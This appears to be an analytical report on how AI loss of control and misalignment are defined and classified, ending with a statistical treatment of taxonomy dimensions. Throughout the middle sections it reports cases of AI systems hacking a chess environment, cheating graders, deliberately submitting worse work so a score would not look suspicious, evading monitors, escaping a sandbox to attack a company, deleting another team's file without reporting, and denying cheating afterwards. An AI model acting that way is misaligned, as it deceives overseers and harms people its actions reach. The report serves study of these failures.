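*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes a short literature review that distinguishes decisive loss, which is quick and overt, from accumulative loss, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up over time. A separate distinction is between active loss, where an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The two distinctions can be combined. An active loss might be accumulative, if an AI system undermines its operators over several years, and a passive loss might be decisive, if an institution hands over its decisions in a week.

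Kulveit and colleagues (2025) developed the idea of gradual disempowerment. As Chin and colleagues describe the argument, economies, cultures and states could each drift away from human preferences because of the incentives they operate under. People could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" without a takeover or any single dramatic failure.

Suppose a company replaces half its staff with AI and lowers its prices, so its competitors must do the same or lose customers. Each company acts reasonably, and each AI system does what its owner wants. But if this happens across the economy, many people may lose the wages that gave them influence over what companies produce. No company chose that result, and none could prevent it alone by keeping its staff.

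An emergency shutdown is a poor remedy here, because there is no single system to shut down and everyone has come to depend on the systems in use. Kulveit and colleagues instead propose measuring disempowerment, preventing AI from gaining excessive influence, and strengthening human influence. These remedies are political and economic, and engineers at an AI company could do little to carry out most of them.

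The available evidence is about small steps toward a general loss of human power. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on its algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. This suggests that software can have a lasting influence on people's opinions even when nobody specifically chose that influence. It doesn't show that such influences will together cause a general loss of power, which also depends on whether voters, courts and competitors resist.

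Stix and colleagues excluded human disempowerment from their report because it was too uncertain for their method. They say that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", since it may be hard to tell when control is lost. But their scale needs an estimate of the damage, and a gradual loss might be well advanced before anyone could make one.

### A score for individual models

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to detect the danger before control is lost. They use "loss of control" for a narrower event, in which an AI system durably operates beyond effective human control and causes irreversible consequences. They draw on theories of harmful human behaviour to propose that this requires three factors: a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring.

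The overall score is the product of three factors, motive, capability and evasion, each scored between 0 and 1. A model that scores 0.5 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.4 for evasion gets 0.12 overall. A model that couldn't evade monitoring at all would get zero, however hostile or capable it was. Averaging the scores would let a high score on one factor make up for a zero on another.

Huang and colleagues tested 13 models on 29 tasks and then put them through 400 longer simulated cases. Models with higher scores failed more often in the simulations, with a correlation of 0.84, so the score accounted for about 70% of the variation between models. Predictions for particular scenarios were less accurate, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.64 in the four areas tested.

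These results are useful, but part of the correlation is built in. A model failed a simulated case only if it carried out a harmful aim and evaded the monitor, and the score is based on much the same behaviour. The study therefore shows that simpler tests can predict behaviour in more elaborate ones. It is unknown whether either kind of test predicts a real loss of control, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they could only use simulations.

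The overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, which the researchers consider too low to enable loss of control. But no real event shows where the dangerous level begins, and the models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were no longer the most capable by the time the study appeared. Capability alone didn't explain the ranking. Most models were good at detecting that they were being monitored, but were much less likely to hide their abilities or sabotage the controls.

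Separating the factors also helped reduce the risk. Huang and colleagues trained one model against only the misaligned motives on which it had scored badly. Its failure rate in the simulations fell from 32% to 25%, with little loss of general ability. Training against all five motives in the framework lowered the rate by the same amount but made the model noticeably worse at other tasks. When the researchers also told the monitor which forms of evasion to expect, the rate fell to 22%.

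### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts give different answers when applied to the same cases:

| Case | Chin and colleagues | Stix and colleagues | Gradual disempowerment | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent wipes a database against instructions | Yes, for its owner | No, a deviation | No | No, a contained failure |
| A company replaces staff with an obedient chatbot and service suffers | Yes, for the company | No | Not by itself | No |
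| A software fault makes an AI system black out a country, at a cost of $30 billion | Yes | Yes, bounded | No | No, there is no misaligned motive |
| A misaligned system evades its monitors and causes human extinction | Yes | Yes, strict | No, unless it followed a gradual loss | Yes |
| AI systems obey their owners while most people lose their influence | Yes | Outside the scope | Yes | No |

The two accounts that focus on serious AI failures conflict most clearly over the blackout. Stix and colleagues count it as loss of control because of its consequences, whatever the cause. Huang and colleagues distinguish loss of control from ordinary technical failure, and their test gives a score of zero to a model with no misaligned motive. A government that used only this test could approve such a model even if it had a serious software fault.

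Any test of individual models could miss the last case, because nothing is wrong with any of the systems separately. Barrett's review makes a related point about safety engineering, where control is lost when a whole system leaves its safe limits, which can happen even if every component behaves as intended.

The accounts also leave open when a loss of control becomes a harm. Suppose an AI system copies itself to servers that its developer can't reach and then does nothing for a year. On the economic scale of Stix and colleagues, it has caused almost no damage. Chin and colleagues would say that the developer has lost control if the developer wanted to keep the system contained. Barrett and colleagues describe one view that losing control of an AI is a psychological harm in itself, and a more common view that it creates a hazardous state from which harm may follow. The second view fits the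 chain from hazard to harm better. The escaped copy is a hazard from the first day, and recording it as one doesn't require proof that it has caused psychological harm.

### If everyone loses control all the time

Chin and colleagues accept that, under their proposed definition, a person missing a train, a company damaging goods and a government losing an election can all be losses of control. A critic could reasonably object that calling something a loss of control gives nobody a reason to worry if the term covers both a missed train and human extinction. Such a broad definition would also make a count of these losses almost meaningless. Stix and colleagues had already warned that, without a clear definition to act on, people might raise false alarms over events that fall short of loss of control.

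Chin and colleagues reply that total control was never possible, and that the important question is whether people can recover from a particular loss. The Titanic, their example, could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. With four, the crew would have lost control of part of the ship and probably still reached New York. They compare this to stability in mathematics, where some systems settle after a disturbance and others move further and further away. They therefore recommend building systems that can absorb small failures, and keeping the ability to change goals when one becomes impossible.

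This is good advice for someone who designs a ship or runs a hospital, because small losses can reveal where a larger one might begin. It is a weaker answer to the objection for someone who classifies incidents. The missed train and the catastrophe now differ mainly in recoverability, which is very close to what Stix and colleagues call persistence, and the wide definition sets no threshold for it. Because the label alone wouldn't distinguish the two cases, an analyst who adopts that definition would have to record whose control was lost, over which goal, and how hard it would be to regain.

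## The different failures called misalignment

Misalignment is one possible cause of a loss of control, but the word doesn't specify whose intentions a system departed from or how that happened.

Suppose an online shop builds an assistant on another company's AI model and tells it to favour products with high profit margins. A customer asks for the cheapest kettle. The assistant recommends one for £60 and says nothing cheaper is available, although the shop sells one for £25. The shop got the sale it wanted, but the customer paid too much, and the model's developer may have forbidden lying to customers. Recommending the £25 kettle would have suited the customer and the developer but not the shop, so neither answer is aligned with all three.

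### Misaligned with whom

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches very skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. This definition is practical for a company that can retrain its own model, but it excludes harm that the developer intends. If a developer deliberately trained a model to hide safety defects from regulators, the model would count as aligned. The case wouldn't count as misuse either, because the paper defines misuse as a user's harmful instruction that goes against the developer's intent.

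Alignment with the user has a different drawback, which is that a system that faithfully serves its user will also serve a user who wants to hurt people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They think that alignment methods could in principle avoid raising this risk, but that many current ones plausibly increase it. Aligning a system with society as a whole is even harder, because people want different things. Shah and colleagues would treat most failures to reconcile many people's aims as structural risks, which they separate from misalignment.

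### Five ways to depart from an intention

Naming the party doesn't explain the failure. At least five different things can go wrong, and an investigator needs different evidence for each.

**A badly specified objective** leaves out something its author took for granted. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game, but it hacked the game environment in 88% of its runs. Ward says it edited the file that stored the board. If telling the model to use only legal moves stops the hacking, the original objective was at fault.

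*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a similar test of 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. Strict instructions against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, so missing instructions may explain much of the cheating but can't explain what remained. The strictest prompt also warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, so some models may have responded to the threat and not to the clearer rules.

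**A wrongly learned goal** can come from a correct objective. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, and a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Both did well because the right and wrong goals led to the same behaviour in training. An experimenter can move the coin to find out which goal the agent learned. An agent that skilfully runs past the coin has learned the wrong goal, while one that tries to reach it but falls into a pit only lacks skill.

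**Exploiting the scoring**, often called reward hacking, means getting a high score without doing the task properly. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the research group METR, in which the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. If it stopped once it believed that those tests no longer affected its score, that would be good evidence that it was pursuing the score. This failure is hard to separate from a badly specified objective, because a scoring rule is also an objective that somebody wrote. The chess hack could belong in either group, depending on whether "win" was the whole task or a stand-in for playing well.

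**Deliberate deception** is an attempt to give someone a false belief. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Concealment that lowers the model's score is strong evidence of deception, since an incompetent system wouldn't do it on purpose and a system that only pursued a high score would have no reason to. Researchers can also check whether the concealment stops when the model believes nobody is watching.

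**Incompetence**, which some classifications record as a separate dimension, doesn't require a wrong goal. The medical scribe that reportedly added psychedelic mushrooms to a patient's record is a likely example, because the false entry had no obvious benefit for anyone. Incompetence is the best explanation if a system's errors are haphazard and become rarer with clearer audio or a more capable model, but probably not if the errors occur mostly when they raise the system's score.

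### Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks

Shah and colleagues put deception and several related failures under misalignment, and separate misalignment from three other areas of risk. They group together risks that call for similar remedies:

| Area | What happens | Typical remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | Security, restricted access to dangerous capabilities, monitoring |
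| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend | Better oversight in training, then monitoring and limits on access |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | Testing, safety checks on actions, staged deployment |
| Structural risks | Harm arises from interactions among many people, organisations or systems, and changing one of them wouldn't have prevented it | New norms and institutions |

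They acknowledge that the areas can overlap and don't cover everything. A case from July 2026 fits two of the areas. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

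The attack was misalignment if the agents knew OpenAI didn't intend it. It was plausibly a structural failure too, because the agents worked together and correcting one would have left the others unchanged. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents can pick up cheating from each other. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

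But if all 1,200 agents ran on the same model, OpenAI could have corrected them together by retraining it, and the case would no longer meet the definition of a structural risk. The classification depends on whether "one system" means an agent or the model behind it. An analyst who must choose a single area has to settle that question first, whereas recording both areas allows the analyst to consider both retraining the model and closing the unapproved channel.

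The boundary between misalignment and mistakes is harder to apply, because it depends on what the system knew. In a test that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This was misalignment if the agent knew about the other team, and a mistake if it didn't. Shah and colleagues interpret knowing very broadly, to include biases that a model has learned as a kind of instinct, so they would probably classify some apparent mistakes as misalignment.

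None of the four areas obviously covers a manager who carelessly gives an agent permission to delete other teams' files. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list organisational failure separately from misalignment and harmful human use, and argue that the three can have different causes and safeguards.

### A model that sided with its grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developer intends, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, watching the model doesn't show which it has learned. Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing the model's beliefs.

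They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain style of code and that users preferred the alternative, while another copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the copies couldn't simply imitate an example. The basic measure is a difference between two rates:

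gap = (rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't) − (rate when the other party wants it and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. Each copy had to learn about both parties because, in earlier trials, models that learned only one party's preference often attributed it to the others.

The researchers began with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. For these they used log-odds instead of raw rates, so that they could compare common and rare behaviours. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Its preferences among those three changed much less.

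They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task completed, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
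| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a test about falsifying reports showed a similar pattern.

When the grader wanted the task completed, the late version was usually aligned with the grader and misaligned with OpenAI's leadership. Calling it "aligned" or "misaligned" therefore means little unless the speaker says with whom. In the condition with the 9% result, the model kept its promise 91% of the time, even though it had learned that the leadership wanted the task completed. The honest runs were therefore misaligned with the leadership's supposed wishes, but an evaluator who saw only those runs could easily conclude that the model valued honesty for its own sake.

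The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The invented documents also had side effects, since both copies of the early version broke the promise less often than the original. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. It worked less well on a model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of four tests. The increase during o3's training is therefore more convincing than any single rate.

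### What a cheating rate establishes

Most tests of AI agents count behaviour without changing the agents' beliefs. The AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. Among other things, it measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

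The differences between the best and worst models are large enough to matter to a company choosing an agent, but small differences are less reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

The rates are much weaker evidence of motive. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that people want to know there is "reasonable alignment in there by default". A low rate is consistent with such alignment, but a model could also get one because it predicts that a grader will penalise cheating, detects the test or fails to find the loophole. A model could get a high rate by trying to maximise its score or by misunderstanding the limits of a task. Gray Swan counts the deletion of the cache file as reward hacking, but it may have been carelessness. Since Gray Swan lists reward hacking under loss of control, the same deletion could be classified as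 reward hacking, loss of control, and either misalignment or a mistake.

A cheating rate isn't a fixed trait of a model either. Vaid gave agents a new problem with no record of their teammates' work. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A model that rarely cheats when tested alone could cheat much more in a team.

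### Why outsiders can rarely tell

A coding agent might change a test so that a faulty program passes, and the changed file would look the same whatever the cause. The agent may have been told only to make the tests pass, or it may have learned in training that editing tests is a normal part of repairing code. It may have been trying to get a higher score, or counting on nobody noticing the change. It may also have mistaken a correct test for a faulty one.

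To choose between these explanations, investigators would have to rerun the agent with different instructions, a different grader or no apparent supervision. Sometimes they would also need its training records. A journalist or database editor usually has an account of one event and no way to rerun the agent.

Asking the model doesn't solve the problem. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests. When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI suggests that some models may have misunderstood the rules, and its use of the word "cheating" doesn't necessarily imply an intention to deceive. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI lacked full access to the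 reasoning of two models, and most outsiders have far less access than a government institute.

In one of AISI's tests, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert. Someone who saw only the alert would have seen an attempted break-in, but AISI, which ran the test, also knew that the task was faulty.

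News coverage can make a motive look more certain than it is. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reported that agents had tried to trick a human into running malicious code. "Trick" implies an intention to deceive. That may be accurate, but someone classifying the incident from that word alone would record deception without knowing whether anyone had ruled out other explanations.

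### The case for one word

The difficulty of diagnosis is also a good reason to keep the broad term. When an agent escapes its test environment, engineers have to cut off its access before they know whether it deceived them or misread an instruction. "Misalignment" also names what most of these failures share, which is that a system works toward something other than what a person intended.

One of these failures may also lead to another. Højmark and colleagues compared an open model with a copy that Redwood Research had trained in a way that rewarded cheating on coding tests. In a test of coding style, the original shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points and the copy by 86, although the invented documents never mentioned the cheats the copy had learned. A model that learns to exploit the scoring of one kind of task may therefore develop a general habit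 of pleasing graders. Researchers could miss this connection if they separate the two failures too early.

These are good reasons to start an investigation with the broad term, but weaker reasons to keep using it alone. A clearer instruction can correct a badly specified objective but may do nothing about a deceptive model. More varied training is the standard remedy for a wrongly learned goal, but Højmark and colleagues warn that it may not work on a model that seeks reward, because that model can also satisfy the grader on the new examples. Incompetence fits the term worst, since an AI scribe that mishears a patient isn't pursuing any goal. An analyst could first record a case as "apparently misaligned with the developer, cause unknown", then add the cause if someone with access to the model finds it.

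## What makes two dimensions independent, and how to test it

Recording "misaligned with whom" and "why" as separate dimensions helps an analyst only if the answer to one doesn't already settle the other. Designers of taxonomies often claim this independence by calling their dimensions orthogonal, which in geometry means "at right angles". *AgentDoG* (2026), for example, calls three questions about AI agents orthogonal: where a risk comes from, how it appears while the agent is working, and what harm it does. The answers can still be linked, even though the questions are clearly different.

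### Two kinds of independence

Two dimensions are logically independent if every value of one can occur with every value of the other. *Faceted Classification* (Frické, 2011) gives an example of two dimensions that are not independent. A shop catalogues its pedal-powered vehicles by kind (unicycle, bicycle, tricycle) and by number of wheels (one, two, three). Only three of the nine combinations are possible, because each kind is defined by its number of wheels.

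Two dimensions are statistically independent if knowing one answer doesn't help anyone predict the other. For every pair of values a and b, this means:

probability of a and b together = probability of a × probability of b

In the same shop, kind and colour are logically independent because a tricycle can be any colour. But if most tricycles are for small children and most children's models are red, a customer who hears "red" can guess "tricycle" with some success.

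Statistical independence is a stricter condition than every combination of values being possible. If two values each occur but can't occur together, their joint probability is zero, whereas statistical independence requires it to equal the product of their individual probabilities, which is positive. The red tricycles show that two dimensions can allow every combination and still be statistically dependent.

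A scheme needs logical independence because without it some answers are redundant and others contradict each other. Designers can achieve this through the definitions they write, but they can't ensure statistical independence, which also depends on the world and on which cases reach the database. For example, voice-cloning scams are deliberate and usually aim at money, so intent and financial loss will go together in any collection with a lot of fraud. Finding such links is one reason to keep a database, so removing them isn't desirable. A link is a problem when it is so strong that the second question adds very little information, or when the wording of the questions created it.

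### From library shelves to computer faults

The idea of describing things by freely combining terms owes much to libraries. Older library schemes listed every class in advance. S. R. Ranganathan, an Indian mathematician and librarian, had cataloguers build classes from parts instead. According to Hjørland's *Facet analysis*, he was inspired by a Meccano construction set he saw in a London toy shop in 1924. Each part comes from a facet, a group of concepts of one kind. Ranganathan used five facets: personality (what distinguishes the subject), matter, energy (an action), space and time.

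Frické's simpler example is an antique dealer who combines "chair", "French" and "19th century". If she has 20 kinds of furniture, 10 places and 8 periods, her 38 terms produce 1,600 classes, and she never has to list them.

Within a facet, cataloguers usually choose one value, so choosing "French" excludes "German". Frické objects that this works for chairs but not for books, because a book can cover two centuries. AI incidents raise the same problem, since one crash can injure a passenger and destroy a car. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, deals with this by distinguishing two kinds of list, one where the analyst picks a single value and one that allows several. Either kind can work, as long as the designer says which it is.

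Hjørland thinks the facet tradition relied too much on logical division and too little on studying the things it classified. He quotes John Stuart Mill's complaint that Linnaeus grouped plants by their numbers of stamens and pistils, although the plants in a group had little else in common. A dimension can be completely independent of the others and still be useless, such as Critch and Russell's example of whether the day of the month is a prime number.

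Software engineers adopted the vocabulary to classify defects. *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) describes an IBM scheme in which the programmer who fixes a defect records its type. There are eight types, including "function", which requires a formal design change, and "assignment", which affects a few lines of code. The paper compares the scheme to x, y and z coordinates, but it mostly uses "orthogonal" to mean that the eight types are mutually exclusive. Mutual exclusivity is a property of the values within one dimension, and it doesn't show that two dimensions are independent.

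The scheme works because defect type and stage of development are statistically linked. Function defects should appear early and become rare by the final tests. In one troubled IBM project, they grew to almost half of all defects by the last period, a sign that the design was faulty and needed another review instead of more testing. If defect type were independent of stage, the proportion of each type would have stayed the same throughout every project, and no one could have used the programmers' records to detect the problem this way.

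A 2004 classification of computer faults by Algirdas Avizienis and three colleagues shows how far a scheme can fall short of free combination. It has eight viewpoints with two values each:

- the fault arose in development or in operation
- it was inside or outside the system
- it was natural or human-made
- it affected hardware or software
- its objective was malicious or not
- it was deliberate or not
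- it was an accident or came from incompetence
- it was permanent or transient

Eight such questions give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but the researchers identified only 31 as likely.

Some of the other combinations make no sense. A cosmic ray that corrupts a computer's memory has no objective, intention or level of competence, so a natural fault leaves only four questions open, or 16 combinations. The scheme also doesn't apply the questions of intent and competence to malicious faults, which gives another 16. Non-malicious human faults can vary on six questions, which gives 64. These rules reduce 256 combinations to 96. The rest of the reduction comes from other restrictions, such as classifying all natural faults as hardware faults, and from judgements about what is likely. Avizienis and his colleagues expected that people might identify more combinations later.

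A database with such questions needs a "not applicable" value separate from "unknown". Otherwise one coder might mark the cosmic ray "not malicious" and another "unknown", and the first label would add it to the total of honest human mistakes.

### A hundred invented incidents

Suppose a database contains 100 incidents, and its coders have recorded who acted and whether the harm was intended:

| | Intended | Not intended | Total |
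|---|---|---|---|
| Human acted | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| AI acted | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If the two dimensions were statistically independent, half of the 60 human cases would be intended, because half of all cases are. The table would then show 30 intended human cases instead of 50, and 20 cases in the cell that now contains 0.

The phi coefficient measures the correlation between two yes-or-no questions. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each fully determines the other. To calculate it, multiply the two diagonal pairs of cells, subtract one product from the other, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

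phi = (50 × 40 − 10 × 0) / √(60 × 40 × 50 × 50) ≈ 0.82

Mutual information measures how much one answer reduces uncertainty about the other. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Half of the incidents were intended, so a coder who knows nothing else about a case has exactly 1 bit of uncertainty about intent. If the coder learns that an AI acted, none is left. If a human acted, the odds are 50 to 10, and the remaining uncertainty is:

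−(5/6) × log₂(5/6) − (1/6) × log₂(1/6) ≈ 0.65 bits

This applies to 60% of incidents, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 bits. Someone who predicts intent without knowing the actor will be right about 50 times in 100, and knowing the actor can raise that to 90.

Given these figures, a designer shouldn't call the two dimensions independent. There is still good reason to keep both questions, because the remaining 0.39 bits all come from the human cases, where it matters a great deal whether the person was a fraudster or a tired nurse. It would be reasonable to warn readers that "60% human" and "50% intended" are largely the same finding.

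The designer should also repeat the calculation on a different collection of incidents. If a hospital regulator's files contain 10 intended and 50 unintended human cases, with the AI cases unchanged, phi falls to 0.27, and knowing the actor removes only 0.08 of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about intent. The definitions are identical and the same cell is empty, but the link is much weaker. A figure like 0.82 therefore describes a set of cases and isn't enough on its own to reject a scheme.

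### Testing real classifications

When a dimension has more than two values, a correlation can miss a link completely. For example, equal numbers of novice, intermediate and expert users might be coded as −1, 0 and 1. If the novices and experts always ignore a warning and the intermediate users never do, the correlation between experience and ignoring the warning is zero, even though experience perfectly predicts who ignores it. Mutual information would detect the link, and so would Cramér's V, an extension of phi to larger tables.

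*AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how AI agents behave on everyday tasks, used both measures to compare 253 pairs of behavioural axes (dimensions, in this report's terms) across 3,612 runs by 14 models. Knowing how often an agent searched the web removed 66.7% of the uncertainty about the timing axis, and knowing the timing removed 63.8% of the uncertainty about frequency. The invented incidents give similar results, 61% in one direction and 63% in the other. Part of the link in the real data may come from the labels, because if coders mark an agent that never searches as "not used" on both axes, the second label repeats the first.

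To check whether chance could explain the links, the study also shuffled the labels on one axis 100,000 times and recalculated the measures each time. It shuffled only among runs of the same model on the same task, so that a link wouldn't count merely because some tasks require more searching. The designer of an incident database could likewise shuffle intent labels separately within fraud cases and within medical cases. This would show whether actor and intent are linked within each field, or only because fraud and medicine differ. In a large database, even trivial links can pass this test, so the designer still has to look at how strong the links are.

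Other researchers assert independence without such a test. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) state that their levels of agency (accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious) are independent of how preventable a failure was. Readers can check this against the paper's codes for many reported failures. Scott and Yampolskiy gave 42 failures, or small groups of failures, a single level of agency and a degree of preventability. They rated 4 of the 6 intentional ones trivially preventable, compared with 4 of the other 36.

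These numbers are small and come from a non-random sample, but the definitions make a link between the two dimensions likely. An organisation can usually prevent its own deliberate act by not doing it. An accidental failure, in this scheme, is one that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, so calling it trivially preventable is odd. Scott and Yampolskiy do combine the two labels for a typing error that made a computer game's opponent too easy to beat. The dimensions may therefore be logically independent, but their codes give little support to any stronger claim.

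### What an empty cell means

No AI system in the invented table intended harm, and chance is one of several possible reasons. If none of 40 randomly sampled AI incidents was intended, the true share of intended incidents could still be as high as about 7%, because at that rate a sample of 40 would contain no intended case about one time in 20.

If the cell isn't empty by chance, it may be empty because such cases don't occur in the world or because of how the designer defined intent. Ritchey's method, which explores problems by combining categories, includes a check for this. Analysts compare every pair of values and distinguish combinations that are logically contradictory, implausible in practice, or excluded on normative grounds. Only a contradiction justifies deleting a cell permanently. An implausible combination should stay available because AI systems change quickly and it may occur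 within a year.

For intent, the answer depends on the definition:

| "Intended" means that | Can an AI act with intent? |
|---|---|
| the acting party consciously wanted the harm, and only people have conscious wants | No, by definition |
| the acting party chose the action because it would cause the harm | Yes, if evidence shows that a system did this |
| some person wanted the harm, whoever or whatever carried it out | Yes, for example when a criminal sends an AI agent to defraud people |

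The first definition repeats the mistake in the unicycle example, because answering "AI" fixes the answer to the next question. The second is logically sound but difficult to apply, since outsiders can rarely establish why a system did something. The third is the best choice for a public database because it lets actor and intent combine freely and coders don't have to decide whether machines have intentions. Any scheme that records both actor and intent, such as the MIT causal taxonomy, requires this choice.

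An empty cell can also result from a problem with the people collecting the data. IBM's programmers recorded each defect's type and its trigger, the condition that exposed it. In one design review of a product that interacted heavily with others, the reviewers reported no interface defects found by checking compatibility with those products. Chillarege and colleagues considered this suspicious, because either the development was excellent or the review was poor. The reviewers turned out to lack experience with the other products, so IBM arranged a second review. Similarly, if an incident database contains no cases of harm to prisoners, its users should ask whether anyone is in a position to report them.

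### The price of another question

Adding a dimension takes little labour. Seven questions about 100 incidents require 700 answers, and an eighth adds another 100. At IBM, classifying a defect took from under a minute to four minutes. Chillarege and colleagues recommend using few values, because people then find it easier to choose correctly.

The number of combinations grows much faster. Seven yes-or-no questions make 2⁷ = 128 cells, more than one for each of the 100 incidents. Even if incidents were equally likely to fall in any cell, about 58 cells would be empty by chance, so an analyst would learn almost nothing from finding a particular cell empty. Any two of the questions make only four cells, with an average of 25 incidents in each. Researchers can therefore study pairs of dimensions with a modest database, but they need a much larger one to study all the dimensions together.

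Designers can also check pairs of values for contradictions. Seven dimensions with six values each produce 279,936 combinations, as Ritchey notes, which is far too many to read through. But seven dimensions form only 21 pairs, each with 36 pairs of values, so a team needs to make only 756 comparisons. Ritchey reports that ruling out the contradictory pairs typically eliminates 90% or even 99% of the combinations.

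Comparing dimensions in pairs can miss a dependency among three. Suppose a database asks whether an AI's output was correct, whether the human reviewer accepted it, and whether the reviewer made the right decision. Any answer to one question can occur with any answer to another. But the reviewer was right only if he accepted a correct output or rejected a wrong one, so any two answers determine the third. Only four of the eight combinations are possible, and one of the questions is redundant. To find such cases, designers should also take a sample of complete combinations and try to invent a realistic incident for each.

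### What the HARM66+ removal test shows

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) presents HARM66+, a taxonomy of more than 66 types of harm in eleven categories. Khan and Prithula say they designed it to be mutually exclusive and orthogonal. They tested each category by imagining the taxonomy without it. They considered a category orthogonal if removing it meant that some ethically important harms could no longer be expressed without losing moral meaning, and they found that all eleven categories met this criterion.

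The test shows that no category is redundant, but overlapping categories can also pass it. Suppose one category contains bodily injury and blackmail, and another contains blackmail and theft. Removing the first would leave no place for bodily injury, and removing the second would leave no place for theft. Both categories therefore pass, even though blackmail belongs to both. Similarly, two arrows at an angle of 45 degrees are both needed to reach every point on a page, even though they aren't at right angles.

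Khan and Prithula claim that the same list of categories is both mutually exclusive and independent, but these claims conflict. If categories are mutually exclusive, knowing that a harm belongs to one rules out all the others, so the categories can't be independent. Values of the same dimension should be mutually exclusive, and different dimensions should be independent of each other.

The list contains near-duplicates. "Fraud, counterfeit, embezzlement" comes under economic and corporate harm, and "Fraud, Scams, or Financial Exploitation" under financial or occupational harm. Political oppression also appears twice. Khan and Prithula could reply that the first of each pair concerns institutions or society and the second concerns individuals, since this is how they divide the whole taxonomy. That would make the types distinct, but only by including the victim in the definition of the harm.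 Their separate classification of victims, ENTITY7, would then partly repeat the classification of harms.

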